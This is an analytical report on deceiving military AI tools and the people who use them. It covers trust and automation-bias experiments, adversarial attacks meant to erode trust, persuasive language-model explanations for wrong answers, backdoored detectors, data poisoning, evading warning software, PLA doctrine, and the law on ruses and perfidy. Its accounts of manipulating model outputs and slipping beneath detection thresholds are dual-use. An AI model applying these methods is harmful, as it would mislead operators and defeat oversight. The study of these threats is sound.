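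A unit under this attack could set the software to refer fewer cases. The software would then have to classify the uncertain cases itself, which are the ones it is most likely to get wrong. If it dismissed them all, an enemy could hide a real launcher by making it look ambiguous. If it flagged them all as targets, the backlog would shift to whoever approves the strikes. If the unit kept the safeguard, though, so many needless referrals might lead the operator to distrust the tool.

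## Attacks on the operator's trust in the tool

An operator can reject a tool's correct warnings out of distrust or act on its mistakes out of misplaced trust. Both errors have happened without an enemy causing them. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew rejected that output. In 2003 failures in the Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

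A deceiver can try to make operators trust a tool too little or too much. Thompson (2021) calls these aims "unjustified mistrust" and "unjustified trust" in *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School.

A deceiver can make an operator mistrust a tool without having access to it. The operator may then delay using the tool or look for a fault that does not exist. But the mistrust has to last as long as the operation that depends on it, even though the operator regularly sees the tool work.

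Increasing an enemy's trust in its tool helps a deceiver only if the tool has a fault the deceiver can exploit, such as a backdoor. Thompson suggests that the deceiver could then draw attention to the tool's genuinely good test results. But if the enemy finds and repairs the fault, the deceiver will only have increased the enemy's trust in a sound tool.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how much they trust a tool. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how often a person's final decision follows the tool's advice. An officer under orders to use a tool may rely on it without trusting it, and one who trusts it may still overrule it when the image is clear. A deceiver needs to change reliance, because a change in trust has no military effect unless it affects decisions.

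Reliance is hard to measure, and two measures of it can give very different results. Suppose an operator judges ten images before seeing the tool's answers, agrees with the tool on six, and then switches to its answer on one of the other four. The reliance fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match the tool's, is 70 per cent, but it includes the six images on which the operator already agreed. The switch fraction, which is the share of disagreements in which the operator adopts the tool's answer, is 25 per cent. It isolates the tool's influence but is based on fewer decisions, so it varies more by chance.

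### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

When a system raises many false alarms, people may respond to it more slowly or less often, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the "cry wolf phenomenon".

Alarm researchers distinguish two responses, which *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) calls "compliance" and "reliance". Compliance is acting on an alert. Reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, is not acting while there is no alert. In principle, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses only reliance. But *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment with 32 students in which false alarms weakened both.

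The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and the other three had an aid that sounded an alarm. The aid was perfect for one group, raised 32 false alarms for another, and missed 32 failures for the third. Both faulty aids were therefore right 60 per cent of the time. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

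| Share of cases in which students agreed with the aid | Perfect aid | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, real failure | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Alarm, no failure | – | 35% | – |
| No alarm, no failure | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| No alarm, real failure | – | – | 5% |

Students whose aid was prone to false alarms still acted on 93 per cent of real alarms, probably because they could check the gauge. But they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students whose aid missed failures. They also followed the moving target less accurately than students with a perfect aid, even when no alarm had sounded, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge instead of relying on the aid to warn them.

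Students with the miss-prone aid caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed, but reported a failure in 18 per cent of the trials where there was none. An imagery operator could not compensate in this way, because checking for misses would mean searching all the unflagged images. The operator would also have to learn of a miss before losing trust in the tool. A deceiver who wanted operators to doubt the tool when it flagged nothing might therefore have to publicise a launcher it had missed, and lose the benefit of hiding it.

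False alarms do not always make people ignore a tool. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), a Canadian study with a defence research agency, 70 students looked for mines in sonar images using software that marked suspected mines. The software raised false alarms on 12 per cent of mine-free images in one part of the experiment and on 24 per cent in another. The team set it to miss fewer mines when it raised more false alarms, so it classified about 83 per cent of images correctly in both parts.

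Doubling the software's false-alarm rate had no significant effect on trust. Students who did not know about the change became more inclined to report mines. Students who knew the rates trusted the software more, and their readiness to report a mine hardly changed. The software did not improve accuracy much. After practice, students were right 84 per cent of the time without it, compared with 81 and 82 per cent with it.

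The two experiments may differ because of how often an alarm was true. The measure for this is the positive predictive value:

PPV = true alarms / all alarms

The PPV was 40 out of 72, or 56 per cent, for Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone aid. The mine-hunting software had a PPV of 87 per cent at the lower false-alarm rate and 79 per cent at the higher one, so most alarms were still worth acting on. The enemy's decoys in the earlier launcher example lower the PPV from about 31 per cent to 7 per cent, well below any that these students encountered.

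No particular false-alarm rate seems to make people give up on a system. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that drivers in one of its experiments ignored warnings whether the system was more reliable or less reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

### Repeated false alarms before a real attack

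The daily German jamming before the breakout from Brest worked by conditioning. A deceiver repeats the warning signs of an attack until the other side stops reacting to them, and then attacks. To condition an operator with an AI tool, the deceiver would repeatedly stage scenes that make the tool raise a flag, and let the operator find nothing there. On the day of the attack, the tool would correctly flag a real launcher, and the operator would dismiss the flag.

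Staged false alarms may erode an operator's trust sooner when the operator has little experience with the tool. An operator might judge a tool by the share of its past flags that proved true. If eight of the first ten were true, ten staged false alarms lower the share from 80 to 40 per cent. If 800 of the first 1,000 were true, the same ten lower it only to 79 per cent. People may give recent mistakes more weight than this calculation does, but a deceiver would probably still do better against a new tool, or by concentrating on one place or type of target where the tool has a short record.

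For the attack to work, the operator must also blame the tool for the error. An analyst who opens a flagged image and sees an inflatable launcher will probably conclude that the enemy is using decoys, and may even trust the software more for having found one. To avoid this, Thompson proposes that the deceiver put a decoy aircraft on a runway when a satellite is due, hide it once the satellite has passed, and then publicise proof that the real aircraft was in another country, too far away to have made the trip. After several such incidents, the operator might suspect the software of misreading images.

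Thompson did not test the idea, and an obvious weakness is that an intelligence service might wonder why an enemy keeps announcing where its aircraft are. Analysts who recheck the original image and still see an aircraft will also have reason to suspect a decoy.

### Mistakes on tasks that people find easy

People may lose more trust in a tool after it makes a mistake if they are sure of the right answer. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* with 225 online workers, who identified birds in photographs with the help of a model that was 96 per cent accurate. For each picture, a participant chose one of nine types of bird, saw the model's answer, and then made a final choice.

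The researchers, who had full knowledge of the model, altered five of the first 16 pictures to make it give a wrong answer. For some participants they chose the five at random, and for others they chose pictures that people were likely to feel sure about. They also varied the wrong answer, which was either random or the type of bird the model rated least similar to the one in the picture.

To find pictures that people would feel sure about, the team had first asked 179 other people to identify birds without help. If most of them gave the same answer for a picture, the researchers treated people as confident about it. They then trained a second model to predict whether most people would agree on a new picture, which it did with 87 per cent accuracy. The method measures agreement within a group, so a particular participant might still have been unsure about an "easy" bird.

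The researchers used the last ten pictures to measure the effect. They had not altered any of them, the model was right about all ten, and earlier volunteers had disagreed moderately about what they showed. Anyone who relied less on the model for these pictures was therefore more likely to make mistakes.

| Measure | Effect of attacking easy pictures instead of random ones |
|---|---|
| Reliance fraction | Lower; p = 0.031, η² = 0.021 |
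| Stated trust | Marginally lower; p = 0.07, η² = 0.015 |
| Switch fraction | No significant difference |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the choice of pictures had no effect. η² (eta squared) is the share of the variation between participants that the choice of pictures accounts for, which was about 2 per cent for reliance and 1.5 per cent for trust. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random participant who saw attacks on easy pictures would have relied less on the model than a random participant from the other group about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

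The result for reliance is also statistically fragile. Its p-value of 0.031 would not be significant under a strict correction for testing three measures, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The switch fraction, the more direct measure of the model's influence, did not support this result. Every group saw five attacks, so the experiment compares two ways of choosing targets and cannot show how much the attacks reduced reliance overall. The type of wrong answer made no significant difference.

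If the effect is real, a deceiver should use different decoys to discredit a tool than to fool its operator. A decoy meant to draw fire has to look convincing, but one meant to discredit the tool should be something that the tool flags as a launcher and no analyst would mistake for one. Under the survival formula, a deception fails when the operator rejects the flag, but here the deceiver wants the operator to reject it. The false detections that RAND's patches caused in the digital test might have served this purpose.

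Lu and colleagues also designed an algorithm that estimates a person's current trust and decides whether the next attack is worth making. On data about human decisions, it gained more from each attack than simpler schedules did. Enemies in the field would have trouble using the algorithm because they would seldom see what an operator does with each flag.

An attacker who discredits a tool can no longer mislead people through it, for example with a backdoor. *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) describes attacks that erode trust as self-limiting. In its experiments, which used simulated users rather than people, well-timed attacks influenced decisions more than frequent ones did. A deceiver might let the tool be right for a while so that the operator relaxes, and then cause one serious mistake. Fan, Zhang and Yuan also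 searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Language models can give reasons for their answers, and those reasons may keep people's trust even when the answer is wrong. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested this with 205 people from an American university and an online work platform. Each person saw 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Ten answers were correct and 30 were wrong. A language model had written the explanations for the wrong answers in a chosen style, for instance with citations and a neutral tone.

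The researchers define the trust miscalibration gap as the difference between two averages:

ΔT = trust in wrong answers with adversarial explanations − trust in correct answers with ordinary ones

A gap well below zero means people trust wrong answers less than right ones, as they should. A gap near zero means they trust both about equally, and a positive gap means they trust wrong answers more.

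| Ratings compared | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who said they went by the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| People who said they went by their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | about 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

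The main result is the gap of −0.06, which is 1 per cent of the scale's range and not statistically significant. It covers only the roughly 65 per cent of answers for which people said the explanation was the reason for their rating. This restriction makes the attack look more effective, because it leaves out most people who recognised a wrong answer from what they already knew. Across all answers, trust in wrong ones was about 0.37 lower.

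The results for hard questions are more worrying for intelligence work, where operators often ask about things they cannot easily check. People trusted wrong answers to hard questions slightly more than correct ones. The most effective combination of styles, which included citations or statistics and a neutral tone, had a gap of +0.91. But there were 126 combinations, each with only about 49 ratings of wrong answers, so the highest gap is probably due in part to chance.

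The experiment does not isolate the effect of persuasion, because the wrong responses differed from the correct ones in both the answer and the explanation. It also measured trust rather than reliance. Participants rated the AI's answers but did not have to use them to make a decision, so some might have rated an answer 5 and still chosen a different one.

Repeated mistakes seemed to reduce trust. After one wrong answer that a participant had rated 3 or lower, average trust in the next answer was 4.1, and after ten such answers in a row it was close to 2. The decline may partly reflect differences between participants rather than individuals losing trust, because sceptical people give more low ratings and so account for more of the longer runs.

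An attacker would have to control the tool's explanations. Fan and colleagues suggest doing this through hidden instructions, corrupted training, or software that rewrites the text on its way to the user. An attacker with that much access to a military system might prefer to falsify the information itself, for example by deleting a brigade from the summary. However, a model that has picked up a false claim from a planted web page may produce a fluent justification for it without further action by the attacker. This would require much less access, but Fan and colleagues did not test it.

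### Automation bias in the general public

In the largest of these experiments, Horowitz and Kahn gave a military task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while others read that testing was still under way.

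Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of cases. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, few people were at the expert end of the scale, and only 25 answered both test questions about AI correctly.

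The advice was often right, so changing an answer is not necessarily automation bias. The task was also difficult. In practice rounds without a time limit, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing, which gave them good reason to take advice. People who got every practice answer right followed AI advice in 18 per cent of cases, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

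People changed their answer only about 1.7 percentage points more often when the AI advising them was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in testing.

### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 respondents to the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted only the easier rounds with AI advice.

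| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. The cause could be military training or the kind of person West Point admits. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

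In the last row, both groups appear to have often rejected good advice, but the figure may be misleading. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 easier rounds with advice. The analysis used 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it may have counted as rejecting correct advice.

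Cadets paid more attention than young civilians to descriptions of testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good judgement, which it is if the description is true. But a deceiver might also use it to influence trained users. An officer who has learned to value test results would have good reason to rely on the backdoored detector in the earlier example.

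### Trained staff under time pressure

Experiments with volunteers can show that a manipulation changes behaviour, because researchers assign people to groups at random and can recruit enough of them to detect small effects. But they are a poor guide to the size of the effect on an imagery analyst. Lu and colleagues' participants were paid a base of $1.20 and had just learned to recognise nine types of bird. An analyst may have years of practice, colleagues to consult and a long record of the tool's successes and failures.

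Expertise could strengthen or weaken these effects. An expert analyst can judge more images with confidence, so more of the tool's mistakes would look absurd and might damage its reputation. But an analyst who understands how detectors fail may dismiss the same mistake as a known fault. Persuasive explanations should work less well on someone who knows the subject, as they did in Fan and colleagues' experiment, though even an expert may have no independent knowledge of what is parked in a particular valley on a given morning.

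Time pressure probably increases reliance on the tool, because checking takes time. The 7 to 10 seconds in the aircraft experiments are two to three times the 3.6 seconds per decision that Army leaders want. Neither the bird experiment nor the explanation experiment tested decisions at that speed.

Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found little evidence in March 2026 that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect the staff who use them. It also describes Wharton business school research in which people followed a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". If that happens in a headquarters, teaching operators to recognise a tool's mistakes would not be enough to stop them acting on those mistakes.

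The cadets are the closest of these groups to real users, but they were students doing an exercise for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues also had every cadet judge an aircraft already on the screen, so the experiment could not measure how often people fail to look because a tool has raised no alarm, the error that matters most when an enemy hides something.

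## How armed forces plan such deceptions, and what the law allows

A planner who wants to fool an enemy's AI tool needs to know what the software does with the sensor data, who looks at the result, and how often the enemy's engineers update the model, but outsiders can see very little of this. Even afterward, the planner may not find out whether the deception worked. The law leaves the planner a lot of freedom, but it is unsettled on some tricks that fool only the software.

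### What a planner has to find out

In an article for The Forge, Jacob Simpson considers software that looks for signs of an attack. It tracks features, such as the number of military transport flights a day, and raises a warning when one jumps. A planner who learned that the enemy was counting these flights, and how large a jump would set off the warning, could keep any increase smaller than that.

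Keeping activity below the level that triggers an enemy's warning software takes time. Suppose an air force normally makes 20 transport flights a day, the software raises a warning at 30, and an operation needs 100 extra flights. At 50 extra flights a day, the operation would take two days and trigger the warning. At nine extra flights a day, it would take twelve days and stay below the warning level. An operator who checked the daily counts would see only slightly more flights than usual, so both the operator and the software would miss the operation.

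If the software keeps learning from new data, the planner could instead add flights gradually over several months, until the software classifies a busy day as normal. Simpson compares this to hackers who enter a network so slowly that its defensive software learns to treat their activity as ordinary traffic.

A planner can also mislead the people who build the tool. Nobody has data from a war that hasn't happened, so Simpson expects developers to train such software largely on simulations based on intelligence assessments of the other side. If a deceiver misleads the people who write those assessments, the developers will train the tool on false assumptions without anyone tampering with their files. The tool's operators will probably share those assumptions and see nothing odd in the results.

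The enemy's organisation may also offer clues about its software. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece, recommends using Conway's law, the observation that software tends to mirror the structure of the organisation that built it. For example, if an agency's radar and imagery teams rarely talk, their tools may exchange data badly. The planner also has to learn whether an operator opens the flagged image, reads only a summary, or sees nothing before a weapon acts.

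### Matching the story to the tool and the operator

The planner can then decide what each of them should believe.

| Aim | What the tool should report | What the operator should think |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a launcher from a tool that screens images first | No launcher | Nothing in particular, because no flag appears |
| Draw fire onto a decoy | A launcher | The flag is right |
| Discredit the tool | A launcher | The tool has made an absurd mistake |
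| Disguise a tank that the tool can still detect | A tank | The tool has mistaken a lorry for a tank |

The false story has to reach the enemy through sensors it uses, and in a believable order. CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* sketches one sequence. Drones first play the sounds of moving vehicles and imitate a headquarters' radio traffic. Decoy vehicles then give off heat for infrared sensors to detect, and a few small strikes imitate the start of a larger attack. Each step gives the enemy's fusion system new evidence of the same attack, and an operator who checks one source against another will find they agree.

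The proposal is inspired by the Ghost Army, an American unit of about 1,000 soldiers that carried out more than 20 deceptions in Europe in 1944 and 1945. In March 1945 it helped hide the Ninth Army's crossing point on the Rhine by simulating two divisions elsewhere with dummy guns and extra radio traffic. CSIS wants the US Army to create similar units, led by colonels, in its reserve and to field the first by 2027.

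### Why feedback is hard to get

CSIS suggests measuring how often the opposing side redirects its sensors because of a deception, how its reserves move, and how long its analysts take to realise they have been following a false lead. Staff can collect this in an exercise, where they have both sides' records. In war, a planner mostly sees what the enemy does and has to work out why.

Bayes' rule shows how much one observed reaction is worth:

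odds after = odds before × P(reaction | deception worked) / P(reaction | deception failed)

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decoy has fooled the enemy. The enemy will send a drone to the site 80 per cent of the time if the decoy has worked, and 30 per cent of the time, on routine patrol, if it hasn't. Seeing a drone raises the planner's estimate to 73 per cent, and a second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 88 per cent.

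Deceptions that hide something give weaker evidence of whether they work. In the earlier example of testing a backdoor with marked vehicles, one trip that drew no reaction would raise the estimated chance that the backdoor works from 50 per cent to only 59 per cent.

These calculations apply to people as well as software, but people leave more evidence of what they believe. An analyst who is fooled by a decoy may mention it in a message, and Allied planners in the Second World War could check whether some of their deceptions were working by reading decrypted German messages. A model's label may never leave the enemy's network. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, points out that someone who makes soldiers "invisible" to a model often cannot know what label it gave them instead.

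The model may also change without warning. A drone looks the same from outside after a software update, so a planner can't tell whether last month's test result still holds. Suppose a paint pattern hides vehicles from the enemy's detector today, and each day there is a 5 per cent chance that an update will defeat it. After two weeks, the chance that the pattern still works is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 per cent.

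Even when the enemy fires at a decoy, that doesn't show whether the decoy fooled the AI tool or only the operator. The tool may have flagged it as a target and an operator agreed, or the tool may have missed it and an operator may have mistaken it for a target without help. A planner who wants to repeat the trick needs to know which happened, because retraining the model would stop it only in the first case.

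Simpson proposes rehearsing against a simulated copy of the enemy's system. That would help at first, but the copy would go out of date at the same unknown rate as any other test. Simpson accepts that poisoned data will give only a brief advantage, since the system will learn from its mistakes, and puts more hope in the enemy losing trust in it. Simpson thinks a single success might damage that trust permanently. The article gives no evidence for this, and the US Army kept using Patriot after the fatal accidents of 2003.

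### Chinese ideas for attacking data, algorithms and computing power

The most developed public scheme for deceiving military AI comes from China. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is working towards "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout its operations, which RAND (2026) describes as a top priority of Xi Jinping. According to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Chinese writers consider data, algorithms and computing power important to this kind of warfare. Chinese plans for defeating an enemy's AI cover the same three areas. Singer and Graham summarise these plans from a 2025 series in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, and from related Chinese research.

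| Target | Methods |
|---|---|
| Data | Junk or corrupted examples; coatings and emitters that make one vehicle resemble another to cameras, radar and heat sensors |
| Algorithms | Inputs designed to exploit a model's weak spots and send it on fruitless searches |
| Computing power | Physical strikes and cyberattacks on data centres and links; electromagnetic noise that ties up processing capacity |

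PLA Daily argued that the most reliable approach is to attack all three at once. This makes sense against a team of people and software. If decoys increase the number of flags while noise slows the computers that rank them, the operator has more to check and less help choosing where to start.

Chinese authors have made similar arguments under their own names. *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (Chen, 2022), from the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, says that adversarial examples could delay or block an opponent's "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Pei and Shi (2026), of the PLA's National Defence University, report that experts expect "algorithm confrontation" to become more important. According to Chinascope, which summarises Chinese media in English, a *People's Daily* article of 1 January 2026 claimed that AI systems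 for electronic warfare were moving from experimental theory to active use, and that they could make opponents waste fire on decoys while real forces exploited the gaps.

PLA writers also worry about their own officers. In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in a model's training data. It recommended adding deception to simulations and holding war games in which operators practise spotting and overriding bad advice.

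Later commentary called for "cognitive consistency" between operator and tool. The proposed war games let instructors see when officers override a wrong algorithm and have them explain why, so the aim seems to be an operator who understands the tool well enough to disagree with it for good reasons. Taken literally, consistency would be dangerous, because an operator who always agrees with the tool will not notice when a deceiver has fooled it.

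### The exercise at Zhurihe

Singer and Graham describe a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue force fired on the Red force's artillery and appeared to destroy it battery by battery. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half its firing units.

Red's commander explained afterwards that the range was full of decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of troops and units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had mistaken the fakes for real targets, and Blue had revealed its own positions by firing at them.

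The exercise shows that the PLA practises deceiving forces that use AI, and that at least one commander did it well enough to satisfy the controllers. It is much weaker evidence of how easily the AI was fooled, because the account doesn't give the number of decoys, the share that the software flagged, or what Blue's operators saw before they fired. Decoy guns drew artillery fire long before AI, and Blue might have fallen for these without it. A single success is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and newspapers are more likely to hear about exercises in which a clever deception works.

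Other drills and research suggest a wider effort, in which the PLA, or researchers close to its concerns, were preparing to face deception as well as use it. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added real and false targets to its training, so that pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 Chinese study set out how unmanned underwater vehicles might recognise and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship.

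### How far published writing shows capability

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese officer, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, of which 132 dealt with military AI. Takagi found that the writers were well aware of AI's weaknesses. They warned that enemies could contaminate training data, and that camouflage and deception leave an army with true and false reports that are hard to tell apart. Most reconnaissance data also arrive without labels, so a model can't easily learn from them. An army that worries about such problems in its own systems has good reason to expect them in its enemies' systems too.

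Articles like these show what officers discuss, which may differ from what forces prepare for. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, found this difference in Russia. Before 2022, Russian theorists wrote that manipulation, deception and surprise, aided by new technology, might even make war unnecessary, while the armed forces kept planning for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence. Chinese publications may follow policy more closely than Russian ones because China's leadership defines the official view of how warfare is changing, but they aren't evidence that China has working equipment.

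Procurement documents are somewhat better evidence, because they show what an army is willing to pay for. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, found requests for decision-support tools and for technology to generate and detect deepfakes. It also reports that the PLA sees decision-support tools as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. That is hard to reconcile with PLA Daily's advice, since officers who need the tool to make up for weak judgement will struggle to notice when it is wrong.

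Chinese companies sell some of the equipment. According to Singer and Graham, one advertises camouflage that works against radar, infrared and visible light together, and another sells full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. But CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Chinese experts have doubts about the PLA's military data, high-end sensors and testing standards, among other things. A force that tests its own AI poorly will have trouble measuring whether it can fool anyone else's. Convincing evidence would be published hits and misses from a series of exercises against the same software, with and without decoys, but no army appears to have released such results.

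### Fog of war machines and deceptive drones

Geist and Blumenthal, whose 2019 article argued that data fusion would create openings for deception, also predicted "fog of war machines", automated planners that work out how to make the enemy's information as misleading as possible. Such a planner could test thousands of arrangements of real units, decoys and radio signals against a model of the enemy's sensors, and recommend the one that gave the least accurate picture. But its advice would be only as good as that model. A plan optimised against an outdated detector might work less well than a simple camouflage net, which doesn't depend on how the detector works.

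The US Army has moved deception closer to the centre of its plans, at least on paper. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception and guile are emerging as primary tasks for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations. Drones suit the work because they can move decoys and transmitters without risking a crew. Shaw argues in Small Wars Journal that squads should also build false observation posts and decoy obstacles, because a drone can now reveal a single soldier's position to senior headquarters.

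C4ISRNET goes further than these proposals and calls for an American doctrine of AI countermeasures. The doctrine would exploit Conway's law, pollute language models, play on the biases of enemy leaders to degrade their AI systems, and use radio-frequency weapons against computer hardware. A 2026 article in Taiwan's navy journal recommends using contaminated data and tactical decoys against the PLA's decision-support software.

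Ukrainian ideas about deception are easier to find in practice than in doctrine. Ukraine's decoy drones make Russian crews fire and reload, and Maurin's argument for attacking the whole targeting chain grew out of the fighting there. European writers have tended to warn about deception. In Switzerland, Meier wrote a scenario about forged satellite images for a government that might be the victim.

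Deception can also provoke a stronger reaction than its planners intend. In August 2026, a US special operations leader warned that deception using AI could raise the chances of a large conflict (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). If a planner tries to tie down a few brigades by making an enemy's warning software report a major attack, the enemy's commanders might respond to the attack they think is coming.

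### Ruses and perfidy

The main legal text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 37 permits ruses, meaning acts that mislead an enemy or induce it to act recklessly without breaking any rule of the law of armed conflict. It gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Kwik also cites an expert manual on air and missile warfare that lists false electronic, optical and acoustic signals as ruses. Nets, tyres, inflatable launchers and patterns that stop a detector from reporting a tank are therefore lawful in principle.

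Perfidy is a narrower kind of deception that invites an enemy to trust that the law protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that trust. Standard examples are pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. Lying about where a tank is isn't perfidy, because no law obliges the enemy to spare a tank.

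The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its law of war manual also bans killing or wounding by perfidy. A separate rule forbids misuse of the red cross emblem even if nobody is hurt.

### A lawful, an unlawful and a disputed case

A missile unit places heated inflatable launchers in an empty valley. The enemy's detector flags them, an operator agrees, and the enemy fires. This ruse is lawful because the decoys pass, to both the detector and the operator, for a target the enemy may attack, so the deception doesn't exploit anyone's trust in legal protection, and because the missiles land where there are no civilians.

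In an unlawful case, soldiers hide in a van painted with red crosses. The enemy's detector labels it an ambulance, and an operator looks at the image and lets the van through a checkpoint, where the soldiers shoot the guards. The deception breaks the law, whether or not software was fooled first, because the operator believed that the law required them to spare the van and the soldiers used that belief to kill.

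Suppose soldiers in ordinary uniform wear a patch that makes an automatic gun's software label them as civilians. They walk past the gun and kill the guards behind it. No operator is watching, but anyone who looked would see soldiers. Whether this is perfidy depends on whether misleading the software counts as inviting an adversary's confidence.

Kwik prefers the view that Article 37 refers to a human adversary, and that a machine can't be fooled because it only executes its programming. The article's phrase about leading an adversary "to believe" something supports this reading. Kwik also sets out the opposing view, in which the gun is an extension of its owner's will. On that view, the owner instructed the gun to spare civilians, and the soldiers exploited that instruction just as they would have exploited a sentry's orders.

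The purpose of the rule supports the opposing view to some extent. If software regularly misclassified soldiers as civilians because of such deceptions, armies might configure it to give the civilian label less weight, and real civilians would be harmed as a result. But to convict the soldiers, a court would have to stretch a phrase about belief to cover a software calculation, which criminal courts are usually reluctant to do.

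If the gun's software instead sent its label to an operator who saw only the word "civilian" on a map and held fire, a person would have been deceived about a protected status, and Kwik thinks the case for perfidy would be stronger. The same patch could therefore be lawful against one army and unlawful against another, depending on how each reviews its software's output, and the soldiers using the patch might not know which kind of army they faced.

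Intent also matters, because a patch designed to produce the label "civilian" is easier to condemn than one designed only to prevent the label "soldier", even if both give the same result. Investigators might be able to learn which was intended from the designers' files, but probably not from the patch itself. Whichever view is right, the soldiers would not have broken Article 37's ban on killing, injuring or capturing by perfidy if they had only walked past the gun and harmed nobody.

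Kwik discusses a related trick that makes software detect dozens of imaginary civilians on the roof of a military compound and cancel a strike. Kwik's first instinct is that this only resembles the use of human shields, because no real civilian is in danger.

### When a trick diverts a weapon onto civilians

Tricks that make a weapon fire at the wrong thing raise the question of who counts as the attacker. The law places its strictest duties on the attacker, who must check that the target is military, take feasible steps to spare civilians, and call off a strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A deceiver who is not an attacker must still take constant care to spare civilians but does not have to make that comparison.

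A patch or a corrupted file is harmless in itself, so Kwik judges it by the violence that its maker intended or could reasonably foresee.

| What the deceiver wants the enemy's weapon to do | Is the deceiver carrying out an attack? |
|---|---|
| Fire on the enemy's own forces | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its fire on anything else | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
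| Overlook the deceiver's forces | Usually not |
| Make mistakes of any kind | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |

The third row is the most contentious. Suppose a defender hangs banners that an enemy's autonomous drones misidentify as tanks, so that the drones use up their missiles while a real column escapes. This raises no difficulty in open desert, but in a town some of those missiles will probably hit homes, even though the defender doesn't want them to. According to Kwik, the defender then counts as an attacker and must weigh the expected civilian deaths against the value of saving the column.

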